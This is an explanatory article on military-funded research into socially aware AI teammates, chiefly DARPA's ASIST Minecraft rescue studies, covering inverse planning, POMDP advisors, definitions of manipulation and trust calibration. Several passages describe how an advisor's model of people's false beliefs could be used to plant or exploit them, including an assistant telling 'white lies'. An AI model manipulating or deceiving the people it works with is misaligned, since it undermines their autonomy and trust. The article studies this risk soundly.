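# Military research on socially aware machine teammates and the risk of manipulation

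## Machine teammates, theory of mind and manipulation: the basic ideas

A socially aware machine teammate is a software agent that estimates what the people around it believe, want and know, and uses that estimate to decide what to say or do. Since the 2010s, defense agencies, especially in the United States, have paid researchers to build such agents and test them on people, often in simulated rescue, bomb-disposal or reconnaissance missions. Many of the agents are advisors that watch a team and send it messages while the humans do the task. The work draws on artificial intelligence and the psychology of teams. The risk is that an agent can use its model of what a person believes to exploit that person's mistakes as well as to correct them.

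According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the body that advises the US government on science, the military is investing in AI to process incoming data faster, automate mission planning, and speed up targeting and maintenance forecasts. These investments help little if commanders cannot work with the software, so the report asks for systems that function well as teammates. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, had a program for this called ASIST, which sponsored a coaching tool. *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)* (Elliott and Sandberg, 2021) listed the tool's possible uses: search and rescue, cyber teams, planning, training, "force application" and information operations, which are attempts to influence what an adversary or a population believes and decides.

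### The Sally-Anne test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and to use these to predict what they will do. Psychologists often test it in children with a short story, which *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) describes. A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble.

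The right answer is the basket. To give it, a child has to distinguish where the marble is from where Sally thinks it is. A child who answers "the box" has given the marble's actual location instead of Sally's belief about it. Children traditionally pass at about four, according to *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind*, a 2022 article from the University of Central Florida. In a harder version, Grace secretly watches the whole scene, and the child has to say what Grace thinks Sally thinks.

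Gurney reviews doubts about whether the test measures what it seems to. Children who know where the marble is find it hard to set that knowledge aside, and three-year-olds did much better once experimenters removed this difficulty. In a related visual task, adults respond faster when a figure on the screen shares their view. Researchers long took this for automatic perspective-taking, but others got the same speed-up with a plain arrow in place of the figure, so behavior that looks like mind reading can come from a simpler process.

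The same doubt applies to machines. A program could learn that players with a certain map tend to skip a certain room, and predict their moves well without representing their beliefs. The National Academies committee calls this a "theory of behavior", the kind of understanding a dog has of its handler, and suggests that the ASIST agents might have only that. This limit does little to reduce the risk of manipulation, because someone who can predict what a person will do after each possible message can steer that person, whether or not the prediction involves inferring beliefs.

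### Working backward from actions to beliefs

Machine theory of mind is software that estimates a person's beliefs, goals or knowledge from what the person does and says. A standard way to build it is Bayesian inverse planning, whose origins *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) traces to work by Verma and Rao in 2005 and by Baker and colleagues from 2009 onward. Planning runs from beliefs and goals to actions: a person who wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen walks to the kitchen. Inverse planning runs the other way. It starts from the walk and asks which beliefs and goals would have produced it:

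P(belief, goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The prior, P(belief, goal), is the probability of each combination of belief and goal before the person acts. The likelihood, P(actions | belief, goal), is the probability that someone with that belief and goal would act as the person did. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results so that they add up to one gives the posterior, the updated estimate. The sign ∝ ("is proportional to") stands for the rescaling.

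In an invented example, a searcher in a damaged office building walks past room 3 without opening the door. The software has a sensor reading that indicates a victim in the room, but no direct evidence of what the searcher thinks. She may believe that the room holds a victim or that it is empty. She may want to save as many people as possible, or to reach one badly injured person at the far end of the corridor. Before she reached the door, the software estimated a 60 percent chance that she believed the room held a victim and a 70 percent chance that she wanted to save as many people as possible. It treated the two as independent.

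| Her belief about room 3 | Her goal | Prior | Chance that she walks past | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim inside | Save as many as possible | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.042 | 0.08 |
| Victim inside | Reach the far end | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.126 | 0.24 |
| Empty | Save as many as possible | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.252 | 0.48 |
| Empty | Reach the far end | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.108 | 0.20 |

The four products add up to 0.528, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The probability that she thinks the room is empty has risen from 40 to 68 percent. Since the room is not empty, she probably has a false belief, as Sally does, and a message about the victim would probably help. But there is still a 24 percent chance that she knows about the victim and has somewhere more urgent to be, and then the message would only interrupt her.

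*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a common rule for calculating the "chance that she walks past". The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost is that of the best plan that begins with the action, and β measures how reliably the person picks the lower-cost option. Suppose the searcher has only these two options, and entering an empty room costs her 2.2 units more than walking past. With β = 1, she walks past 90 percent of the time. If the designers halve β throughout the table, as they might for someone tired or distracted, seeing her walk past raises the estimate that she thinks the room is empty to only 58 percent, because a careless person's actions carry less information about that person's beliefs. If they set β too high, the software will treat a mistake as strong evidence of what the person believes.

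*AutoToM* (2025) explains that inverse planning assumes the person acts rationally given the beliefs and goals in the model. This assumption is the method's weakness. Elliott and Sandberg's slides acknowledged that people constantly violate such assumptions, and that the Bayesian models of the time could not represent someone with several conflicting goals. The table above has the same limitation, because its searcher wants either to save many people or to save one, while a real searcher would want both and feel torn.

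### A model of a person inside the machine's own model

A table can describe a task with one door and one step. For longer tasks, researchers commonly describe the person's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a mathematical model of choosing actions when the true state is uncertain. It lists the states the world could be in, the actions available, the probability that each action turns one state into another, the rewards, and the observations, which reveal only part of the state. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.) A discount factor can make later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Because the decision-maker never sees the full state, it has a belief, which *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) defines as a probability distribution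 over the possible states. The searcher's belief might give room 3 a 10 percent chance of holding a victim. If she hears a cry through the wall, that probability rises sharply.

An advisor can have a POMDP of its own, in which the searcher's belief is part of the hidden state. The advisor observes her movements and words, and its actions are to send a message or stay silent. To choose an action, it simulates her decision process, estimating how far a message would shift her belief, whether she would then turn back, and how much the team would gain. Gurney describes a fuller version, the interactive POMDP, in which each agent keeps a model of the other agent's models. This matters because the searcher also has beliefs about the advisor. If she thinks that it speaks up only in emergencies, she will mistake a routine reminder for an alarm, and an advisor that does not model her view of it will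 not foresee her reaction. Each added layer of modeling requires much more computation and does not always help. In work that Gurney cites, reasoning about what others think one thinks helped in unpredictable negotiations but did harm in simpler ones.

If somebody changes the reward, a search for the message that best corrects a belief becomes a search for the message that best plants a false one. Kambhampati (2019) acknowledges this openly in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, an article based on research for the US Navy and Air Force. Humans can lie because they can model other minds, Kambhampati argues, and a machine with such models can do the same, even for the user's benefit. The article's example is a personal assistant that tells white lies to get its owner to eat better. Seven years later, Gurney names the dual-use potential of these models, meaning their capacity to serve both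 helpful and hostile purposes, as a priority for ethical analysis, but leaves the analysis to others.

### What counts as manipulation

Suppose the advisor's goal is to get the searcher back to room 3. It can inform her that a victim is there. It can persuade her by arguing that this victim has ten minutes to live and the one at the far end has an hour. It can nudge her by putting room 3 at the top of her display, which leaves every option open and works because people tend to choose the first option they see. It can coerce her by locking every other door. Or it can tell her that her teammates have begun to doubt her, because its model predicts that she turns back when she feels ashamed. That last message looks like manipulation, even if her teammates really have begun to doubt her.

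Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, surveyed existing definitions of manipulation and found that they vary along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to change people when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. In the diagrams that Carroll and colleagues use, some path from the system's actions to its reward then runs through a person's behavior or state of mind. The system may never learn to act on this incentive, so a second criterion for manipulation is intent. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves an objective, and they make no claim about consciousness. One proposed test of intent is whether the system had alternatives and whether, by its own model of the world, the action was at least as good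 as any of them. This test is difficult to apply to a language model, whose model of the world is implicit in its parameters and hard to extract. It is easier to apply to an explicit POMDP, because the designers wrote down the rewards and predictions.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who sees the influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. The definition leaves open what a person must be unaware of, which could be the system's existence, its training, or the way it picks its messages. Harm is the most contested of the four. One definition counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off on balance without it, but applying this requires deciding what would have happened otherwise and what "better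 off" means. The standard hard case is registering people as organ donors unless they decline. This raises registrations by relying on inertia, and writers who welcome the result still disagree about whether it wrongs the people concerned.

For machines built to advise, the case for calling an intervention manipulative has to rest mostly on two of the four axes, covertness and harm. The other two, incentive and intent, can be present in harmless advice. A military advisor whose reward is the team's score has an incentive to change what the team does, and if it plans its messages by predicting their effects, it also has intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises, which would be useless if it did not change what students believe.

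Later papers define manipulation differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts any attempt to change a belief or behavior as persuasion, and defines manipulation as harmful persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reserves "persuasion" for open appeals to conscious deliberation, so manipulation is not a kind of persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation mainly as exploiting weaknesses in how people judge, and treats covertness as common but not essential. If an advisor openly frightens a medic into obeying, the medic may well have been manipulated under this last definition, while Carroll and colleagues would have to call it persuasion or coercion.

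*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates two questions that other definitions combine. It first considers whether a system is covertly pursuing an objective that the user has not agreed to, and only then whether that is wrong, since an influence can serve society and still be paternalistic toward the individual. This distinction is especially relevant to military teams, because the interests of the mission and the soldier are not always the same. Most of these definitions treat manipulation as influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* concludes that current frameworks cannot reliably distinguish helpful support from manipulation in AI agents.

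### Why more trust is not always better

Trust calibration is the match between how far people rely on a machine and how reliable it is. People who rely on a machine for everything will find it hard to notice when it misleads them, while people who ignore it get no benefit from it. Human-factors researchers usually call relying too much "misuse" and relying too little "disuse", but *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* uses "misuse" for people being unwilling to delegate to a capable agent. Trust is an attitude, which researchers mostly measure by asking people about it. Compliance means doing what the machine recommends, whether or not it is right, and can be measured from records of what people did.

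In another invented case, a team makes 100 decisions, 60 in clear air and 40 in smoke. The advisor's sensors work well in clear air, where it is right 57 times out of 60, and badly in smoke, where it is right 20 times out of 40. The humans alone are right 70 percent of the time in both conditions. If they ignore the advisor, they get 70 decisions right. If they always comply, they get 77. If they comply in clear air and use their own judgment in smoke, they get 85. More compliance therefore helps until the team is following all the advice it gets in clear air, and complying in smoke as well leads to more wrong decisions. The team needs to know when the advisor fails, so telling them that it is right 77 percent of the time would not be enough.

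ASIST's targets show how easily a program can aim at the wrong quantity. Elliott and Sandberg list, alongside measures of team performance, a goal that more than 75 percent of users report trusting the agent, rising to more than 95 percent in the following phase. The team that always complies could meet that goal with its 77 right answers. Reported trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to reliability. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on decision support, describes a "fluency trap" in which trust often rises but decisions don't improve.

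### Should anyone call it a teammate?

The word "teammate" might have a similar effect, which is one reason people argue about it. The National Academies report presents the view of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who prefers the terms supertools, tele-bots or active appliances. A perfect teammate sounds appealing, Shneiderman writes, but "can designers deliver on this image or will users be misled, deceived, and disappointed?" Terms taken from tools make clear that the machine serves human goals and humans stay in control.

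The National Academies committee saw merit in the objection but rejected it. It argued that a team member need not be human, since soldiers have long worked with dogs and other animals. A group is a team if its members have different roles and depend on each other to reach a common goal. An infantry soldier depends on a helmet and a map, but these are not teammates because they have no role of their own or any understanding to share. An AI system with a role and some autonomy could be a teammate, though the committee admitted that existing systems fell well short. It said that calling a machine a teammate does not imply equal authority, and that humans should be in charge. It also warned against giving machines human-like features, because these encourage people to think of the machines as human.

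This is a good answer to how engineers should think, but Shneiderman was asking, at least partly, what users will think. On that question, the committee offers mainly its own judgment. Some evidence has since come from civilians. In one experiment for *What's in a Name?* (2026), 505 students read about the same AI system joining their team, described as either a "tool" or a "teammate". The "teammate" label led students to credit the system with more agency and more conscious experience, and students who did so also tended to trust it more. Yet once the researchers controlled for those attributions, the label made the system seem less useful and harder to deal with. The students were judging an imaginary system from a written description, in conditions very different from those of a rescue team under pressure.

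Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, quoted in SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, warns that people who treat robots as teammates may get attached to them and expect them to bear responsibility. Sarkar (2023) objects to the term "collaboration" because it gives the machine credit that belongs to the people whose labor went into it.

Another complaint is that the word "team" no longer means anything specific. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 54 experiments on human-AI teams, from 53 papers, by how the members depended on each other, divided roles, led and communicated. They found five main types of team, though some experiments fitted none, and they doubt that results carry over from one type to another. The AI advised others in 32 experiments and managed others in two. None involved negotiation, because no experiment deliberately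 gave the humans and the AI opposing views. The experiments therefore included almost no machines whose aims differed from their partners' without the partners knowing, which is the case that matters most for manipulation.

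## Inferring what teammates know: the ASIST accuracy test of 2021

A machine must recognize that a teammate holds a false belief before it can correct or exploit that belief. DARPA's Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) program tested whether software can recognize such beliefs in real people. Gurney calls ASIST the most systematic attempt to put such software into realistic team settings.

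### The program

In its March 2019 call for proposals, DARPA complained that AI had made little progress in understanding the humans around it. DARPA wanted agents that could infer a teammate's goals and "situational knowledge", meaning what the teammate believes, correctly or not, about the current situation. The agents would then predict what the teammate needed and offer help. DARPA planned three phases over four years, in which agents would work first with one person, then with several, and finally with teams whose members had specialized roles. All of this would take place in virtual worlds, and DARPA suggested Minecraft, a video game in which players move around and alter a world made of blocks.

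DARPA divided the work among three groups. Computer scientists built the agents. Social scientists proposed hypotheses about teamwork and had to register them in advance, with the approximate size of the effect they expected. A third team, mainly from Arizona State University and Aptima, a company that works on human performance, ran the experiments and graded the agents. DARPA barred this team from building agents or proposing hypotheses.

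Two of its members, Freeman and Huang, led the main account of the second study, *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (2021). They and their colleagues counted 320 people from 31 organizations in the program, with six teams building agents and six doing social science, and gave its dates as fall 2019 to summer 2024. DARPA granted the University of Arizona $7.5 million over four and a half years for its agent alone, according to the university's project page, *TomCat*. By the end, the program had data from 1,160 Minecraft games, according to *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (ASU News, 2024).

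### One player with a different legend

The first study, which began in 2020, tested agents on people playing alone. For the second, in 2021, Freeman and colleagues recruited 67 teams of three from Reddit, Discord and a university mailing list. They dropped three teams because of display faults, leaving 64 teams (192 people) with an average age of 22. The players took part remotely and talked over a voice link.

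Each team played two 15-minute missions in a collapsed office building. Players could work as searchers, who moved victims; engineers, who cleared rubble; or medics, who treated the injured. A regular victim was worth 10 points and took one medic 7.5 seconds to treat. A critical victim was worth 50 points, but all three players had to gather to wake the victim before the medic could start. Before the second mission, half the teams got three minutes to plan, while the other half did math problems.

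The experimenters controlled what each player knew. Each player's map showed one section of the building that all three players could see and one that only that player could see, and hid the contents of other sections. The players carried blocks numbered 1, 2 and 3, which they could leave near doorways as signals. In two players' legends, block 1 meant "no victim here" and block 2 meant "regular victim here". The third player's legend reversed these two meanings. In all three legends, block 3 meant a critical victim.

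Suppose that a player finds a room empty and leaves block 1 at the door. A teammate with the swapped legend thinks the block means a victim is inside and goes in for nothing. At a door with block 2, she assumes the room is empty and leaves a victim behind. Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2023) explain in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* that the experimenters did not tell the players their legends might differ. The experimenters had in effect created the false belief themselves and knew exactly what each player had read, so they could check inferences about the players' beliefs against known answers, which researchers who study beliefs can rarely do.

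### Six ways to model a player

The six agents watched the same missions, but their builders had very different ideas about how to represent a mind.

| Builder | Main method | How the agent modelled players |
|---|---|---|
| University of Arizona | Dynamic Bayes network | It linked hidden beliefs to visible behavior by probabilities, and updated them as the mission went on |
| SIFT | Tree search over action grammars | It treated actions like words that follow a grammar, generated several explanations of a player's behavior, each with its own beliefs, and weighed them |
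| University of Southern California | Recursive POMDPs | It kept several candidate decision models of a player, which could include the player's own models of others, and favored those that fitted the behavior |
| DOLL and MIT | Stories and inverse planning | It built a story of the mission for each player to explain the past and predict what came next, and learned abilities such as speed |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Modular neural network | It inferred beliefs, goals and intentions, and adjusted when players did something it had not predicted |
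| Charles River Analytics | Probabilistic programs | It worked back from behavior to the goals and mental states that could have produced it |

Soares and colleagues describe how the Arizona agent, ToMCAT, makes one of its inferences. Every second, ToMCAT records whether a victim is visible on each player's screen and whether the player lays block 1 or block 2. It assumes that players notice any victim on the screen and keep it in mind for about five seconds. ToMCAT cannot observe whether the player has a victim in mind, which legend the player received, or which legend the team has adopted. Each of these three unknowns has two possible values, and for each of the eight combinations ToMCAT estimates from recorded missions how likely a player is to lay one block rather than the other.

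In an invented example, a player lays block 1 just after seeing a regular victim. Since one player in three has the swapped legend, the starting probability that she has it is 33 percent. Suppose that a player with the swapped legend would lay block 1 here 80 percent of the time, and a player with the ordinary legend would do so by mistake only 20 percent of the time. Under Bayes' rule, the probability that she has the swapped legend then rises to 67 percent. If she does the same thing again, the probability rises to 89 percent.

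The evidence can also disappear if the players notice the mismatch and agree on one legend, because the third player then starts laying blocks like everyone else. ToMCAT therefore tracks the team's adopted legend separately from the legends the players received. Soares and colleagues tested ToMCAT only on each team's first mission, because an agreement carried over to the second could have made the task impossible.

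ToMCAT's explicit variables make it easier to oversee than an ordinary neural network. An engineer can look up which false beliefs it attributes to each teammate, and an inspector who suspected an advisor of exploiting such beliefs could start by checking those variables.

### What the agents had to get right

Freeman and colleagues graded the agents on four measures, which kept their numbers from a longer list.

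| Measure | What the agent inferred or predicted | When | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | The team's final score | Minutes 4, 9 and 14 | 0 |
| M3 | Which map each player had | Three times per mission | 1/6 |
| M6 | Which player had the swapped legend | Three times per mission | 1/3 |
| M7 | Whether the player with the swapped legend would enter a room after seeing a teammate's block | Every time this came up | 1/2 |

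The evaluators chose M1 because an advisor has to estimate how the mission would turn out under different interventions before choosing one. M3 and M6 test whether the agent can infer what each player knows, which it must do to fill gaps in their knowledge and correct their mistakes. M7 is the Sally-Anne test in a new setting, since the agent has to predict a player's action from a belief that may be false.

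For M3, M6 and M7 the score is the share of correct answers. Three maps can go to three players in six ways, so a guesser gets M3 right one time in six. M1 starts from the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. The evaluators divided this by the average team score and subtracted the result from 1:

M1 = 1 − (root mean square error ÷ average team score)

If teams average 400 points and the agent's error is 80, it scores 0.8.

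Guessing is very easy to beat on M1. An agent that ignores the players and always predicts 400 will get 0.75 if the standard deviation of the teams' scores is 100 points. M7 has a milder version of the same problem, because an agent that always predicts the more common choice, whether entering or walking past, will usually beat a coin flip. M3 and M6 are harder to pass this way because the experimenters decided who got what. M6 is therefore the best evidence of the four on whether software can detect a false belief.

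### Humans against agents

The evaluators also had people do the same task, since an agent can beat chance without being good. These observers watched videos that combined a plan of the building with each player's view and the team's conversation. Three observers supplied the benchmark for M1, M3 and M6, and two for M7. The evaluators graded both agents and observers on the 24 missions, out of 128, that they had withheld from the agents' builders.

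The human benchmark beat every agent on every measure. Averaged over the measures, the humans scored 0.47 above guessing and the agents 0.35. If these are simple differences and each measure counts equally, the humans averaged about 0.72, the agents about 0.60, and guessing would have averaged 0.25. Both leads are partly due to the low guessing score on M1. Freeman and colleagues also report an average rank of 1.0 for the humans and 4.2 for the agents, but the agents' figure carries little information. When humans always come first, the six agents fill second to seventh place, and those ranks average 4.5 however good the agents are.

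The six agents beat guessing in nearly all cases, but none was reliably the best. Their accuracy on M1 and M6 rose during a mission. The rise on M6 is what one would expect from an agent that learns a little from every block. The rise on M1 may mean less, since a team with one minute left has little time to change its score. Accuracy on M3 did not reliably rise, apparently because players often ignored their maps and so gave few clues about which map they had.

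The agents were furthest behind the humans on M6 and M7, the two measures that involve false beliefs. Soares and colleagues, by contrast, found ToMCAT's accuracy comparable to that of human observers. Their comparison used only the last answer from each of 12 missions, and a sample that small could easily hide a real difference.

The first study had found the opposite, with agents outperforming human observers. Huang and colleagues (2023, *Topics in Cognitive Science*) describe 57 people who each played three solo missions. A device in the game beeped once outside a room with only low-risk victims and twice if the room held at least one high-risk victim. Some players learned what the beeps meant and how much each kind of victim was worth, some learned only the values, and some learned neither. Observers and agents had to infer which training a player had received. Guessing would be right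 a third of the time. The human observers were right 61.7 percent of the time, and three agents scored 64, 75 and 80 percent. The agents also did better at predicting whether a player would rescue the victim in view, scoring 70, 76 and 96 percent against 67 percent for the humans.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the observers trusted what players said too much. During a pause, one player said he would save a high-risk victim next, but then rescued a low-risk one he happened to pass. Some players explained afterward that such a victim would have been hard to find again. The agents relied mainly on behavior and did not get tired. Listening probably helped the observers in the second study, because teammates who discuss what a block means can immediately reveal that they understand it differently.

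The grading differed too. In the first study, the agents' builders reported their own results, and the 96 percent figure came from repeatedly splitting one set of data into parts for training and testing. Only three of the six agents attempted tasks that matched the observers'. In the second study, the evaluators set the tasks and held back the missions, so its less favorable result deserves more weight.

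The human benchmark also has limits. In the first study, the observers were three graduate students who had worked on the program for more than six months. They could pause the video but not replay it, and any victim they missed counted as a wrong prediction. In both studies, the observers saw and heard the game, while the agents received a stream of time-stamped events. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a trained observer could do, or whether people or agents would predict more accurately with the same information.

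### From an accurate guess to useful advice

DARPA called the second study passive because agents and observers watched the players and made inferences but did not intervene. The study could show whether an agent could identify who had the swapped legend, but not whether telling the team would help, which the evaluators left to the next study. A warning might come after the players had solved the problem themselves, or distract a medic with seconds left.

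Even a perfect inference may have little value if the task does not depend on it. Gurney argues that people could do very well in ASIST's missions without rich social interaction, and that this made the agents' theory of mind largely redundant. The neglected maps fit this argument, because even an agent that correctly inferred which map each player had would have learned something that made little difference to what the players did.

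However, M7 already tests something close to the skill needed to mislead the team, because an agent that scores well on it could choose the block that keeps a player out of a room. Soares and colleagues want ToMCAT to find teammates whose mental models don't match and realign them, but an adversary could use the same inference to decide which mismatches to leave alone. The evaluators scored only the accuracy of predictions, so an agent built for either purpose could have scored the same.

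The second study also gives no evidence on trust calibration, because its players received no advice that they could rely on too much or too little. The evaluators could catch every wrong inference about the legends because they had handed out the legends and knew who had which, but nobody overseeing a real mission would have that information.

### The data behind the inferences

Each participant spent about three and a half hours in the study, much of it on questionnaires. These contained 469 items on 22 constructs, including personality, spatial ability, gaming experience and how players saw their team. The software logged the time and place of every movement, tool use and rescue. The researchers also kept video, audio and transcripts of the conversations. The records filled 280 gigabytes in 2,079 files. The university has since placed data from the study in the ASU Library Research Data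 Repository.

In its call, DARPA went further and invited builders to propose non-invasive sensors of players' physical state. The Arizona team describes cameras and microphones that capture facial expressions and speech. DARPA also wanted a profile of each teammate's expertise, limitations and habits. Huang and colleagues later suggested that agents could build such profiles from the surveys, event messages and videos.

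To infer who had the swapped legend, the model that Soares and colleagues describe used only the victims on each player's screen and the blocks the player laid. It needed no personality tests or voice recordings. Limiting personal data collection would protect soldiers' privacy, but it might do little to stop an agent from finding out what they wrongly believe.

### Language models since 2021

These scores are now out of date, because the six agents depended on models that their builders had fitted to one game, while a language model can answer questions about beliefs in almost any situation described to it. Researchers outside ASIST have tested this ability mainly with false-belief stories, and the results vary a good deal depending on the stories used.

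In an early test by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got 93 percent of such questions right, about the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). Kosinski later had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new tasks, so that models could not have memorized them. On this more careful test, the stronger GPT-4 did only about as well as six-year-olds, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

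Small changes to a story could also make a model fail. In a standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still attributed the false belief to the person. According to the 2026 survey, models that outdid children on simple false-belief questions did worse on second-order ones, about what one person thinks another thinks, and structured tests may make social reasoning look more robust than it is.

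A closer parallel to ASIST is *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (2023), in which language-model agents moved between rooms on a shared mission. During the mission, the researchers asked one agent, for example, whether a teammate who had left room 5 knew what was in it now. With an explicit record of its beliefs, GPT-4 answered nearly 70 percent of the second-order questions correctly.

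GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so their mistakes are poor evidence of what current models can do. But researchers still disagree about how to test models. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), which proposes another test, cites both "LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks" and "Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks".

Some newer systems use a language model within the older mathematical methods. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot view the same construction from different sides, and the robot does not know what the person wants it to look like. The robot infers this by inverse planning, using a language model to predict what the person would do under each possible goal instead of computing the best plan for each one. But an inspector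 can't look up why the language model rated an action as likely, as they could with ToMCAT's eight combinations.

Researchers have also begun to study manipulation directly. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether language models can plan and act to lead others to a particular belief, an ability that none of ASIST's four measures covered.

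## Advising rescue teams in real time: the third ASIST study

In the third ASIST study, the agents moved from watching players to advising them. According to its record in the ASU Library Research Data Repository, the study was meant to test whether an AI system can use a model of a team to decide when to give or withhold advice.

*Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes the study's design. Arizona State University ran 113 teams of three through two 17-minute rescue missions in Minecraft. Fifteen teams had no advisor, 14 had a human advisor, and 84 had one of six AI advisors, with 14 teams assigned to each.

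Each player had a fixed role and knew something the others did not. The medic could tell what kind of injury a victim had. The engineer could clear rubble and knew which rooms were likely to collapse on people. The transporter moved fastest and could detect from a distance whether a room held a victim. To score, the team had to stabilize a victim and then carry them to the evacuation point for that injury. The medic could stabilize a critical victim only with a teammate close by. The experimenters also disrupted both missions. In the first, falling rubble blocked parts of the building, and in the second, the team's shared map stopped working.

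Players talked over a voice link and could lay marker blocks, which also appeared on the shared map. The advisors could only send text messages, to one player, two players or the whole team. The AI advisors did not know in advance where the victims or the dangerous rooms were, but they received every player's actions, markers and field of view, and the questionnaires players had filled in beforehand. The human advisor watched a video feed.

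### The University of Southern California advisor

The University of Southern California (USC) built its advisor on the idea that good teamwork looks much the same whatever the task. Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, explain that the advisor relied entirely on measurements from other research groups' programs and had no model of the building or the rescue.

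One Carnegie Mellon University program scored each player's anger, anxiety, gaming experience, sense of direction and skill at reading mental states from pictures of eyes. Another rated the team's collective effort, skill use, strategy and communication during the mission. It did so without interacting with the team, according to *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (2025). Cornell University's program measured the players' trust in each other, and one from the polling company Gallup estimated who was emerging as a leader, partly from audio and language. Other programs tracked progress on joint tasks, the players' needs and their potential for teamwork.

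The advisor used these inputs to estimate five qualities of the team that nobody can observe directly: how well it managed emotions, coordinated, kept up motivation and confidence, tracked its resources and surroundings, and helped its members. It assigned probabilities to the possible values of these qualities and updated them as measurements came in, as in the POMDPs described in the first section.

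An influence diagram, a chart in which weighted arrows show how one variable affects another, linked the measurements to the qualities. In the diagram, a player's anxiety lowered the team's expected ability to manage emotions, and good coordination sped up progress on joint tasks. The designers drew the arrows and set the weights by hand, using background knowledge and what they call "significant guesswork".

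The advisor could choose from seven messages.

| Message | When it applied | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Between the two missions | Recalled a time when a player was stuck in a trap for very long |
| Cheerleading | A player moved a victim to a triage area | Congratulated the player |
| Lapse report | A player had met none of at least two requests from a teammate | Reported the player's failure to respond |
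| Early notice | Early in the mission | Told the team to value exploration more |
| Late notice | Late in the mission | Told the team to value exploration less |
| Best-practice reminder | A player had at least five unanswered requests | Suggested that someone help that player |
| Activity prompt | The team had been mostly idle for a while | Asked whether there was a problem |

Suppose a player has just carried a victim to a triage area, so a cheerleading message applies. The advisor forecasts the five team qualities with and without the message and picks the option with the higher expected reward, defined as improvement in those qualities. The designers had written into the diagram that the advisor's messages improve these qualities, to give it a reason to send any. Its prediction that praise would help was therefore the designers' assumption and was not learned from watching teams. The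 advisor could send each kind of message only once per mission.

### Low scores and high effort

Pynadath and colleagues report on 13 teams that worked with the USC advisor. These teams had the worst mission scores and were the worst at completing tasks they had started. They also had the best score for collective effort, ahead even of teams with a human advisor.

Several things may have lowered the mission scores. The USC teams had generally done worse on tests of game skill before the missions, the agent sent fewer messages than any other advisor, and it had no model of the task. The effort score is also hard to interpret, because it came from one of the programs that fed the advisor, and the diagram assumed that cheerleading would raise it. An agent that uses a rating to guide its actions can improve the rating more than what the rating is supposed to measure. Or these teams may have tried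 hard regardless of what the advisor sent.

Teams with a human advisor also did not perform significantly better than teams with none, which Pynadath and colleagues call surprising. But with 14 teams in one group and 15 in the other, a standard test would reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly one standard deviation.

The unadvised teams may also have been stronger to begin with. In *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) sorted the transcripts of 222 missions into eight clusters by what the players talked about, and ranked the clusters by average score. Of the 28 missions without an advisor, 16 fell into the three best clusters and five into the three worst. Of the missions with the USC advisor, nine fell into the three best and 13 into the three worst. They conclude that the no-advisor condition happened to get better teams. But the advisors were sending messages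 during the missions that were transcribed, so an advisor that disrupted its team's conversation could produce the same pattern. The skill tests are better evidence that the USC teams were weaker, because the players took them before receiving any advice.

### How the players reacted

Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues followed up in *Improving Teamwork through a Decision-Theoretic Coach in a Minecraft Search-and-Rescue Game* (2023) by listening to the teams' conversations for reactions to the advisor. Most teams acknowledged only one or two of its messages aloud, and two teams acknowledged none. Players responded to 14 of the 38 early and late notices and to none of the congratulations. When one late notice arrived during a team's strategy discussion, the speaker paused, then went on with a plan that conflicted with the advice.

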